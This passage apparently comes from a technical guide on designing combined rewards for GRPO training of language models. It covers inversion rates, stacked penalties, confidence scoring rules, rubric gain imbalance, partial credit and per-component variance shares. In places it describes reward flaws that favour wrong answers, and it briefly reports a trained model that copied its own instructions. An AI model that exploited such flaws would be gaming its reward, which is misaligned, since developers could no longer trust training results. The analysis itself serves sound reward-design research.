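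### Possible overlap and observed overlap

The gap describes what a reward function could do, given the most awkward pair of answers. To find out how often a model actually produces such pairs, the developer samples groups of answers from the starting model, labels each answer as correct or not, and counts the pairs that the total reward ranks wrongly. The inversion rate is

$$I = \frac{\sum_x \#\{(i,j) : i \text{ correct},\ j \text{ not correct},\ R_j > R_i\}}{\sum_x n_x m_x},$$

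where prompt $x$ has $n_x$ correct answers and $m_x$ others, and $i$ and $j$ are always answers to the same prompt. A group with three correct answers and five others gives 15 pairs. If one wrong answer outscores two of the correct ones, two of the 15 pairs are inverted, a rate of 13%.

Ties should be counted separately, since two answers with the same total reward get the same advantage even if only one is correct. Groups with all correct or all incorrect answers contribute no pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so the sample has to include prompts that the model sometimes gets right. Evenly split groups contribute the most pairs. A group of eight answers contributes 16 pairs if four are correct, but seven if only one is. A few prompts of medium difficulty can therefore dominate the pooled rate, so it helps to report the average of the per-prompt rates as well.

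The labels should come from a person or from a checker more careful than the correctness component. If the component supplies its own labels, a correct answer that it wrongly rejects is labeled incorrect, and the pair doesn't reveal the mistake.

An inversion rate of zero doesn't prove that the gap is positive. With 300 independent pairs and no inversions, the true rate could still be about 1%, and pairs from the same group are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. If a rare kind of wrong answer gets a high reward, training makes it more common, so an inversion rate that was negligible on the starting model can grow. But a negative gap may come from answers that no model would plausibly write. The developer should construct the pair of answers that causes the overlap and judge whether a model could reach it in small steps. The "aeio" program is plausible because it is one character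 away from a correct answer.

Training can make some correct answers less likely even when there are no inversions. Suppose that six of eight programs match the reference's structure and score 1.30, a correct loop with a similarity of 0.5 scores 1.15, and the "aeio" program scores 0.70. The ranking is right, but the mean is about 1.21, so the correct loop gets an advantage of −0.28. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever auxiliary components add to a correctness reward and the correct answers' totals are spread widely enough. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that a failed answer also gets a positive advantage if the rest of its group did worse, as the partial-credit answer among three zeros did earlier.

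A positive gap therefore guarantees the order of the advantages but not their signs. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) replaces the total with a rank that puts all correct answers ahead of all incorrect ones, but this also guarantees only the order.

### Penalties that add up

Developers often add penalties one at a time, each too small to matter much by itself, but together they can close the gap between correct and incorrect answers. In the worst case, a correct answer incurs every penalty and an incorrect answer incurs none, so the penalties' maximum values must add up to less than the original gap. In the coding reward, the lowest-scoring correct program earns 0.95 and a failing program can earn 0.70, so the penalties must total less than 0.25. Any two penalties of up to 0.10 each would be safe, but three, for repetition, excessive length and switching languages, could lower the correct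 program's score to 0.65.

Penalties also tend to occur together. An answer stuck in a loop is long, repeats its phrases and compresses well, so three separate penalties can lower its reward for the same fault. The repetition penalty in *Jais 3* avoids some of this repeated counting by using only the largest of its four statistics.

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe a case in which penalties outgrew the reward. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write social media posts, rewarding posts that resembled successful ones on Bluesky. Typical rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8. They also penalized prompt copying, near-identical answers, repetition, certain patterns and empty responses. The model stopped attempting original posts and began to copy familiar text, including its own instructions. Krishnan and Evans attribute this to the combined penalties, which made any original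 attempt risky, and they cut the penalties by 60 to 75%.

They recommend keeping the maximum combined penalty below half of the typical positive reward, but their own figures don't support such a precise limit. They give 0.85 both as the combined penalty that caused the failure and as the reduced maximum after the repair. That is also more than half of even their highest typical reward. The gap between the rewards for a correct answer and the best incorrect one gives a limit that depends on the reward function. If a correct answer earns 1 and the best incorrect answer earns 0.2, the penalties can add up to just under 0.8. If partial credit reaches 0.9, even a combined penalty of 0.1 is too much.

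### Rewarding stated confidence

Some designers ask the model to state its confidence in its answer, and add a component that rewards accurate confidence. A scoring rule turns the stated confidence and the outcome into a penalty. If the rule is proper, a model minimises its expected penalty by stating its true probability of being right. Many rules have this property, but only some are safe to add to a correctness reward.

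Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence $q$ and the outcome $c$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A correct answer with stated confidence $q$ scores $1 - (1-q)^2$, which rises from 0 at zero confidence to 1 at full confidence. A wrong answer scores $-q^2$, which falls from 0 to −1 over the same range. A wrong answer therefore never scores higher than a correct one, and the two tie only when both have a stated confidence of zero.

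The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. With a correctness weight of $\lambda$, a correct answer with stated confidence $q$ earns $\lambda + \ln q$, while a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If $\lambda$ is 1, any correct answer with confidence below about 0.37 scores less than that wrong answer. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 lowers the threshold to about 0.007, but no finite weight removes it.

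Damani and colleagues prove a related result about expected reward. Suppose that a model always states its true probability $p$ of being right. They ask whether it always earns more, on average, by choosing an answer more likely to be correct. Writing $S(p,1)$ for the penalty when the answer is correct and $S(p,0)$ for the penalty when it is wrong, they show that this holds if and only if

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

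For the Brier score, the difference is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a correctness weight of 1 is enough. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with the chance of being right. For the logarithmic score, the difference is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

With the logarithmic score and a weight of 1, a model whose best answer has a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.23 if it gives that answer and states 10% confidence. It can get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Deliberately answering wrong has the higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

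Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Brier version on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was slightly lower than with a reward based on correctness alone (62.1% versus 63.0%), but the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. They did not train a model with the logarithmic score, so the proof is the only evidence against it.

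If the lowest reward for a correct answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one, any other reward component can put the wrong answer ahead. Damani and colleagues also reward the correct format, so a wrong answer in the right format could score higher than a correct answer in the wrong format when both have zero confidence. Correct answers with zero confidence should be rare, but a designer who wants a margin can raise the correctness weight above 1.

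### Rubrics with unequal score gains

Many tasks, such as writing, have no single correct answer. For these tasks, designers often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Another model, the judge, scores the response on each criterion separately, and designers average the scores. They usually intend a response that meets more criteria to score higher. The average would always give this order if the judge returned exactly 1 for each criterion met and 0 for each one not met. But judges that return graded scores don't treat all criteria equally.

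Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$, as the judge's average score for responses that meet criterion $k$ minus its average score for responses that don't. The gain may be large for a vivid, easily checked criterion and small for a vague one. When a designer averages $K$ criteria, meeting criterion $k$ adds $\Delta_k/K$ to the reward on average, rather than $1/K$. Equally weighted criteria therefore have unequal influence when their gains differ, and a criterion assigned weight $w_k$ has an effective weight of $w_k\Delta_k$.

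Suppose a rubric has three criteria with gains of 36, 15 and 15. Response A meets the two criteria with gains of 15, and response B meets only the one with a gain of 36. Ignoring any baseline score, A averages 10 and B averages 12, so the response that meets fewer criteria scores higher. These gains have a realistic spread. Fan and colleagues measured a mean gain of about 22 and a standard deviation of about 9 for the judge Mistral-7B, which scores each criterion by the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No".

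They split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar{\Delta}\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of criteria that response $i$ meets, $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gain, $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if response $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is how far the judge's score deviates from its average for that verdict. In the example, the base signal favours A by 7.33 and the imbalance favours B by 9.33, so the total is −2.

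The imbalance can also favour the better response. On PointRubric, a dataset with known labels for each criterion, Mistral-7B's scores correctly ranked 99.00% of pairs in which the imbalance helped the better response and 86.44% of pairs in which it hurt the better response. Overall, the scores ranked 93.49% of pairs correctly, which is an inversion rate of 6.51% if ties count as errors.

Even a low inversion rate can leave most groups with at least one misordered pair. On a second dataset, with six responses per prompt, Mistral-7B's scores ordered 86.28% of pairs correctly, but only 14.87% of prompts had every pair in the right order. A stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised these figures to 93.41% and 36.99%.

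Giving every criterion the same gain made the ranking worse. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores this way, the share of PointRubric prompts with every pair in the correct order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. Dividing by a small gain enlarges the judge's errors on the vaguest criteria. Reducing each score to yes or no lowered the share to 31.41%, partly because it produced many ties. Clipping extreme scores to an interval estimated from each group did slightly better than the raw scores, at 77.22%. Developers should therefore measure gains on labelled responses and look for a criterion whose gain can outweigh several others, rather than equalise gains automatically.

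### Sanity checks from autonomous driving

Researchers on self-driving cars were comparing rewards with human judgements before training language models this way became common. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and proposed eight checks for a reward function:

| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Reward for behaviour that should help, instead of for the outcome |
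| Preference orderings | Outcomes that the reward ranks against human consensus |
| Indifference points | A tolerance for risk that people would reject |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no component |
| Redundant attributes | Two components that measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until a trained agent behaves well |
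| Incomplete description | Task details missing from the publication |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning. Every check except the one for loopholes can be run without a trained agent.

Checking preference orderings means calculating the reward for two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with one that stays parked. They could calculate both totals for nine of the reward functions they studied most closely, and the crash had the higher total in seven of them. Progress towards the destination earned reward at every step, and the penalty for a collision was too small to cancel it. A reward function that scores a wrong answer above a correct one has the same kind of fault.

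The check on indifference points also covers the two reward functions that ranked the crash below staying parked. It adds a third outcome, a completed trip, and finds the probability $p$ of completing the trip at which driving and staying parked have equal expected reward:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{completed}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

where $G$ is the total reward over the drive. Knox and colleagues converted $p$ into kilometres per collision and compared it with accident statistics. None of the nine reward functions required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver before driving scored better than staying parked. The most cautious of them would favour driving even with 2,000 times that driver's estimated rate of collisions. The comparison is unfair to one of the nine, which was for a racing game.

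The coding reward also has indifference points. Suppose a model can write a simple program that is certain to run but fail the tests, or attempt a harder method that either passes or crashes. With a similarity of 0.5 throughout, the simple program scores 0.55, a pass scores 1.15 and a crash scores 0.30. The two options have equal expected rewards when the harder method has about a 29% chance of passing. Below that, the simple program has the higher expected reward, even though every passing program outscores every failing one. Expected reward is only a rough guide to GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, but the calculation shows how large a chance of passing the reward design gives up for a program that merely runs.

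The fault persisted in later work on driving. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car that waits behind an obstacle and receives a small penalty for every moment it waits. If it waits long enough, the total penalty exceeds the penalty for crashing. They blame both the individual reward components and the way designers combine them, and call for a standard framework for validating rewards.

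### Measuring agreement with human rankings

Finding one badly ranked pair shows that a reward function has a fault but not how widespread the fault is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score between −1 and 1, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's behaviour, and the coefficient measures how well the reward's ranking agrees:

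$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways, $X_0$ is the number tied only by the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only by the person. Without ties, the coefficient equals 1 minus twice the inversion rate, which is the share of the person's ranked pairs that the reward reverses.

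In their driving example, a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A driver who crashes on 10% of trips earns an average of 4, more than a driver who stays parked, but most people would rather stay parked. Of the six pairs among these four options, only this one is reversed, and the coefficient is 0.67. The example also shows that a high coefficient can hide the reversal that matters most, because every pair counts equally. A developer should therefore read the reversed pairs as well as the score.

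The coefficient seems to help people choose between reward functions. In a study of 11 practitioners on a small simulated task, participants picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained with these rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% if not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because one group had only six designers and the other five. Tuning was laborious in both groups, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without. Neither study involved language models.

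The coefficient also needs enough rankings to be useful. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used it to filter candidate rewards for a racing game and found that it predicted which trained agents people would prefer only once the set of rankings was large enough. The project collected just ten rankings per round, over at most four rounds, so the filter probably contributed little to its results.

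## How partial credit changes what the model learns

Two reward functions can rank every correct answer first and still produce different models, because they score partly correct answers differently. An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to everything else, while partial credit adds values in between. Those values let a model learn from prompts it can't yet solve, but they can also lead it to keep giving partly correct answers. The outcome depends heavily on how often the starting model gives each kind of answer, which a developer can estimate by sampling its answers.

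### Groups with nothing to compare

A group whose answers all get the same reward produces no update. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the chance that an all-or-nothing reward gives no variation in a group of $G$ answers is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If the model gets a prompt right 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers have no variation in reward. Suppose that another 60% of its answers are partly correct and all earn the same partial credit, while the remaining 39% earn nothing. The chance of no variation then falls to $0.01^8 + 0.60^8 + 0.39^8$, or about 2%.

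Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, make the same case for rubrics. A yes-or-no checker can return only two rewards, whereas a rubric with five yes-or-no criteria can return 32 if every combination of met criteria adds up to a different total. Early in training, when most answers are flawed, the extra reward levels let the algorithm tell bad answers from nearly complete ones.

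Partial credit also changes which answers training makes more likely. In a group with one correct answer, four partly correct ones and three worthless ones, an all-or-nothing reward gives the correct answer an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38. If partly correct answers earn 0.5, the correct answer's advantage falls to 1.89, the partly correct answers rise to +0.38, and the worthless ones fall to −1.13.

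If a group of eight answers has four that are partly correct and four that are worthless, the all-or-nothing reward gives no update. Partial credit gives the partly correct answers an advantage of 1 and the worthless ones −1. When only 1% of answers are fully correct, 92% of groups contain no fully correct answer, so most updates push the model towards partly correct answers.

### How training stalls

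*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses this effect mathematically in a simplified model with one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output $y$ has a score, called a logit, and outputs with higher logits are more probable. In the simplest version, where the outputs have no features in common, the logit of $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the model's expected reward. An output that is already common therefore gains faster than a rare one with the same advantage.

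One of the paper's simulations has five outputs. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad ones each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 15%. The expected reward is 0, so the best output's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre output's at 0.40, eight times as fast. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best output at first becomes less likely. Once the mediocre output has nearly all the probability, there is little left to compare it with, and learning almost stops.

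Lowering the mediocre output's reward to −1 removes the problem. The expected reward becomes −0.9, the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.095, and the mediocre output's logit falls at a rate of 0.05. Training therefore reaches the best output sooner with a reward that is wrong about the mediocre output than with an accurate one, which explains the paper's title.

The main theorem states that the delay can exceed any chosen length of time if the best output starts out rare enough, but the proven slowdown grows slowly as that output gets rarer. If the best output starts with probability $\pi_0$, training takes time at least on the order of $\pi_0^{-14/13}$ when the mediocre output earns credit, and at most on the order of $\pi_0^{-1}$ when it doesn't. The ratio of these bounds only doubles as $\pi_0$ falls from 1% to one in a million, although the true ratio of training times may be larger.

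The theorem also assumes that outputs have nothing in common. In a real language model, training on one answer changes the probability of similar answers. The paper shows that a mediocre output need not stall training if it resembles the best one. If the two are similar enough, giving the mediocre output the lowest reward can prevent the model from ever concentrating on the best output, because training pushes both down. The theory therefore doesn't favour all-or-nothing rewards in general. It gives more reason to reward the vowel-removing program that leaves every "u" in place, which is one character from correct, than to reward one that returns its input unchanged.

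### An experiment with two constraints

The researchers tested the idea on language models by adding the same two constraints to 4,000 ordinary user requests and training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The partial reward gave 0.5 for each constraint that an answer satisfied. The all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

In one pair of constraints, the answer had to start with a verb and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The starting model satisfied one of these much more often than the other. With partial credit, it learned only the easier constraint, but with the all-or-nothing reward it could learn both. When the starting model satisfied the two constraints about equally often (exactly 13 numbers, and every word on a new line), both rewards tended to work. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. The researchers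 tried several pairs for each model and reported the ones they considered representative, so the experiments show that partial credit can stall learning, but not how often it does.

The all-or-nothing reward was also unreliable. On the uneven pair, Qwen3-1.7B learned both constraints in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether it happened to produce enough fully correct answers during training.

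Even this success rate relied on large groups. Each step used 16 prompts with 96 answers each, or 1,536 answers. If one answer in 1,000 satisfied both constraints, the model would produce about 1.5 such answers per step. With only eight answers per prompt, it would produce one about every eight steps. An all-or-nothing reward is therefore likely to fail more often with small groups on tasks this hard.

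Qwen3-1.7B learned both constraints with partial credit in two uneven pairs described in the paper's appendix. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required an answer that starts with a verb and counts from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both constraints in only one of these pairs. That reward often failed when the starting model almost never satisfied both constraints.

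This may be because partial credit rewards an answer for meeting the harder constraint even if it misses the easier one, so the model can learn each constraint separately. Uneven starting frequencies are therefore a warning sign, but they don't reliably predict a stall.

### Pass rates in programming

Programming tasks have an obvious form of partial credit, the fraction of tests a program passes. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this pass rate with an all-or-nothing reward, keeping everything else the same. They trained three models for 768 steps each, with 16 programs per problem, and tested them on 403 other problems. They used GRPO for all three models and also tried RLOO on one. RLOO is a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes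 every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

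Partial credit sped up early learning with GRPO but didn't improve the final results. Pass@16 was about two points lower with partial credit in every row of the table, a difference of roughly eight problems. Because the difference is small and Li and colleagues give one result per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, the table is better evidence that partial credit didn't help than that it did harm.

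Li and colleagues argue that the result arises because the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force program may pass most tests even though its method can never pass them all, while a program with the right method and one small bug may fail nearly every test. When no program in the group is fully correct, the updates from such programs point in different directions and partly cancel. A lack of variation can't explain the result. In the groups that had any variation, 47.2% of programs had a pass rate between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of the groups had at least three different rewards.

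When most of a problem's tests are easy, partial credit gives little extra reward for solving the hard part. If a problem has 18 easy tests and two hard ones, a program that passes only the easy tests earns 0.9, and passing the hard ones adds just 0.1. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled programs from Qwen3-8B for a set of competition problems and counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were easy. They also compared using the pass rate as the reward with using an all-or-nothing reward. With the pass rate, far fewer groups of programs all received the same reward, but the trained model solved fewer problems. They got better results by giving more weight to rarely passed tests and adding a separate reward for passing them all.

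Designers can also set partial credit too high by hand. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. Passing tests can raise the reward from 0.6 to 1.0. A program that prints one word and ignores the problem therefore gets 60% of the maximum reward. A model that rarely solves a problem but can easily print a word is much like the simulated model with a common mediocre output.

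Some developers use partial credit at first and then switch to an all-or-nothing reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* cites an earlier experiment in which this worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout, for a model that almost never answered correctly at the start. Li and colleagues switched after 256 steps and found no clear benefit (40.6% pass@1 and 57.8% pass@16, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GRPO). The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues' model could already solve many of the problems and so needed partial credit less. This difference may also explain why partial credit helped Clay and colleagues teach a model a film line that the model almost never produced.

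### Results from mathematics and medical advice

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, Sahoo (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy was 40% with a reward for exact answers plus a small format bonus, 28% with a continuous reward that gave credit for near misses, and 33% with two schedules that moved between these rewards.

This experiment is too small to generalise from. It used one random seed, 200 training steps, four answers per prompt and 100 test problems. The 12-point difference has a standard error of nearly 7 points from the choice of test problems alone. The continuous reward also included scores for fluency, length of reasoning and consistency, so partial credit may not have caused the difference.

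In *CADENCE*, Jha and Kumar (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one, and one part of their method was partial credit for numbers close to the right answer. They report that partial credit raised the fraction of answers with nonzero reward from about 49% to 55%, though their abstract gives the starting figure as 38%. Removing it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 66.3%, averaged over five seeds.

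Five seeds make this result more reliable than Sahoo's, but it is weak evidence about GRPO. Jha and Kumar's method makes any answer with a positive reward more likely, whereas GRPO does so only if the answer's reward is above its group's average. The fraction of nonzero rewards is also different from the fraction of groups whose rewards vary. In a group of four with two correct answers, the rewards already vary, so the group produces an update without partial credit for the other two. Jha and Kumar's threshold for counting a wrong answer as rewarded is also very loose, since it includes any number whose error is less than nine times the size of the right answer.

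*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested partial credit on medical questions, where a language model judged each answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with eight answers per prompt and three seeds per design. They grouped each rubric's criteria into two to five broad requirements, such as ruling out an emergency, and used criteria written by physicians to measure how appropriate the answers were.

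| Reward | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full or no credit for each requirement | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 ± 1.4 |
| Four levels of credit for each requirement | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 35.1 ± 0.9 |
| Full or no credit for the whole answer | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 33.5 ± 1.2 |

The differences in appropriateness are much smaller than the spread between seeds, so we can't tell from this experiment which design is better. Only the last row is a true all-or-nothing reward, since an answer can meet some requirements and miss others. With that reward, about two thirds of groups had no variation, yet the model's answers were about as appropriate as with the other designs. Coverage was slightly lower, which the researchers attribute to the weaker signal. Losing most groups evidently doesn't have to ruin a run if the remaining groups contain useful comparisons.

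### Counting the starting model's answers

Since neither design is best for every task, the developer needs to find out what the starting model can already do. The developer samples groups of answers with the same group size, temperature and length limit as in training, labels each answer as correct, partly correct or worthless, and scores it with both rewards. This gives how often each kind of answer occurs, the fraction of groups whose answers all get the same score under each reward, and the fraction of groups with at least one correct answer. If the task has several constraints, the developer should also count how often the model meets each one and how often it meets them all.

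The table shows some possible results for groups of eight, assuming all prompts are equally difficult and all partly correct answers earn the same reward.

| Correct, partly correct and worthless answers | No variation, all-or-nothing | No variation, partial credit | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 6% | 0.1% | The all-or-nothing reward already gives enough variation |
| 1%, 60%, 39% | 92% | 2% | Partial credit gives frequent updates but may stall the model |
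| 0%, 5%, 95% | 100% | 66% | Only partial credit gives the model anything to learn from |
| 1%, 95%, 4% | 92% | 66% | Partial credit mainly teaches the model to avoid worthless answers |

The case with 1% correct and 60% partly correct answers is the hardest to decide. Larger groups help, because 47% of groups of 64 would contain at least one correct answer, compared with 8% of groups of eight. The developer could also add easier prompts, or start with partial credit and switch once correct answers become more common. If the model never gives a correct answer, a gate that withholds all reward until the answer is correct leaves it with no reward to learn from, as an all-or-nothing reward would.

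Developers should directly count the sampled groups that have no variation instead of putting an average success rate into the formula. If a model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 50%. At that rate, the formula predicts that fewer than 1% of groups of eight will have no variation, but the actual share is 100%.

A sample may also contain no correct answers because they are rare. If none of 1,600 answers is correct, the true rate could still be about 0.2%. That rate would give three correct answers per step in a run that samples 1,536 answers per step, but only one about every four steps in a run that samples 128. The estimated rate therefore has to be compared with the number of answers the run will sample.

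The counts don't show whether partly correct answers lead towards correct ones, so the developer should read some of those answers. A program with one wrong character is a useful step towards a correct program, but a brute-force program that passes the easy tests may not be. Experiments haven't established the frequencies or the similarity at which partial credit starts to do harm. If the counts are ambiguous, short training runs with each reward on a small set of prompts give better evidence. Several seeds are necessary because the all-or-nothing reward can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

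A low fraction of groups without variation can be misleading when the reward has many components. In the coding reward, eight programs that all run but fail the tests usually get different totals, because some resemble the reference program more than others. GRPO then makes the programs that most resemble the reference more likely, whether or not they are closer to passing. To see how often programs in a group differ on the tests, the developer has to count the groups again using only the passing component.

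## Measuring which component drives the update

When all the programs in a group run but fail, similarity alone can determine how the coding reward ranks them, even though passing has twice the weight of similarity. A developer can measure this kind of influence by calculating each component's share of the total reward's within-group variance. The calculation needs only the component scores for a sample of groups.

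### Why a weight doesn't show influence

A component affects the advantages only if its value differs between answers to the same prompt. Its weight sets how much a difference of a given size changes the total reward, but how large the differences are and how often they occur depend on the model and the prompts.

If a component returns 0 or 1, has weight $w$, and gives a score of 1 to a fraction $p$ of a group's answers, the variance of the weighted component is $w^2p(1-p)$. When one of 64 answers in a group is correct, a correctness component with weight 1 has a variance of 0.015. A format component that half of the answers satisfy has about the same variance with a weight of only 0.25.

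Some components also vary in far more groups than others. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines a component's active-group density as the fraction of groups in which it varies. In groups of eight, a component that answers satisfy half the time varies in 99% of groups, while one that they satisfy 2% of the time varies in 15%. Some developers rescale each component to the same spread within every group, but this doesn't remove the difference. The paper shows that, with this rescaling, the sum of a component's squared advantages over a whole batch is proportional to its density.

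The 15% also applies to a component that answers satisfy 98% of the time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that a component the model has nearly mastered can keep substantial influence on training as long as its score varies within groups.

### Deriving the share

Let $X_k = w_k R_k$ be component $k$ after weighting, with a negative weight for a penalty, so that the total reward is $R = \sum_k X_k$. The covariance of two quantities is the average, over the answers in a group, of the product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. The variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so

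$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Cov}\Bigl(\sum_k X_k,\, R\Bigr) = \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(X_k, R).$$

Dividing both sides by $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ gives one term for each component, and the terms add up to 1:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_k, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_k) + \sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(X_k, X_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

Each pair's covariance appears twice in the variance of the total, and the formula assigns one copy to each component in the pair. The code can divide by either $n$ or $n-1$, as long as it is consistent, because the factor cancels.

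An answer's advantage is also a sum over the components. Each component contributes its deviation from its group mean, divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Multiplying this contribution by the whole advantage and averaging over the group gives the component's share. Since the average squared advantage is 1, the share is the fraction of it that comes from that component.

Components' shares can also be added to get the share of a group. The 34 components of OCRia-1's reward, for instance, form 16 groups, which Rangapur and colleagues call panels. A developer can start with a few broad categories, such as content, formatting and penalties, and look at individual components only where a category's share is surprising.

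The same formula appears in *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components* (Shorrocks, 1982), which studies how much earnings, investment income and transfer payments each contribute to inequality in total income. If variance is the measure of inequality, the natural rule defines each source's contribution as its covariance with total income. Indefinitely many other rules are possible, and the choice of rule matters when components are correlated.

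### The correlation between a component and the advantage

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, approach the same question through correlation. Their first theorem states that, in GRPO,

$$\mathrm{Corr}(X_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(X_k, X_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_k},$$

where $A$ is the advantage, $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the weighted component and $\sigma$ that of the total. The proof takes one step, since the advantage is just the total reward shifted by a constant and divided by another, and neither operation changes a correlation. They state the theorem for infinitely large groups, but for the same reason the equation also holds within a finite group if the variances and covariances come from that group. The values then differ from one group to the next.

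The numerator is the same as in the share, so

$$\text{share}_k = \mathrm{Corr}(X_k, A)\cdot\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma}.$$

If the components are uncorrelated, each component's correlation with the advantage is $\sigma_k/\sigma$, and its share is the square of that correlation. Ichihara and colleagues simulate two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so their shares are about 4% and 96%.

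Ichihara and colleagues conclude that the advantage correlates more strongly with components that vary more. This is true of uncorrelated components, but a component that varies little can also have a high correlation if it rises and falls with one that varies more. If a designer adds a copy of the correctness component with a hundredth of its weight, and nothing else varies, the copy's correlation with the advantage is 1, but its share is about 1%. The share is therefore the better guide to which component produces the ranking. The correlation is more useful for predicting which scores training is likely to raise, because a component can improve along with another without contributing to the update.

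A second theorem gives the same correlation for Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing all of a group's advantages by one number can't change each component's relative contribution to them.

### An example with three rewards

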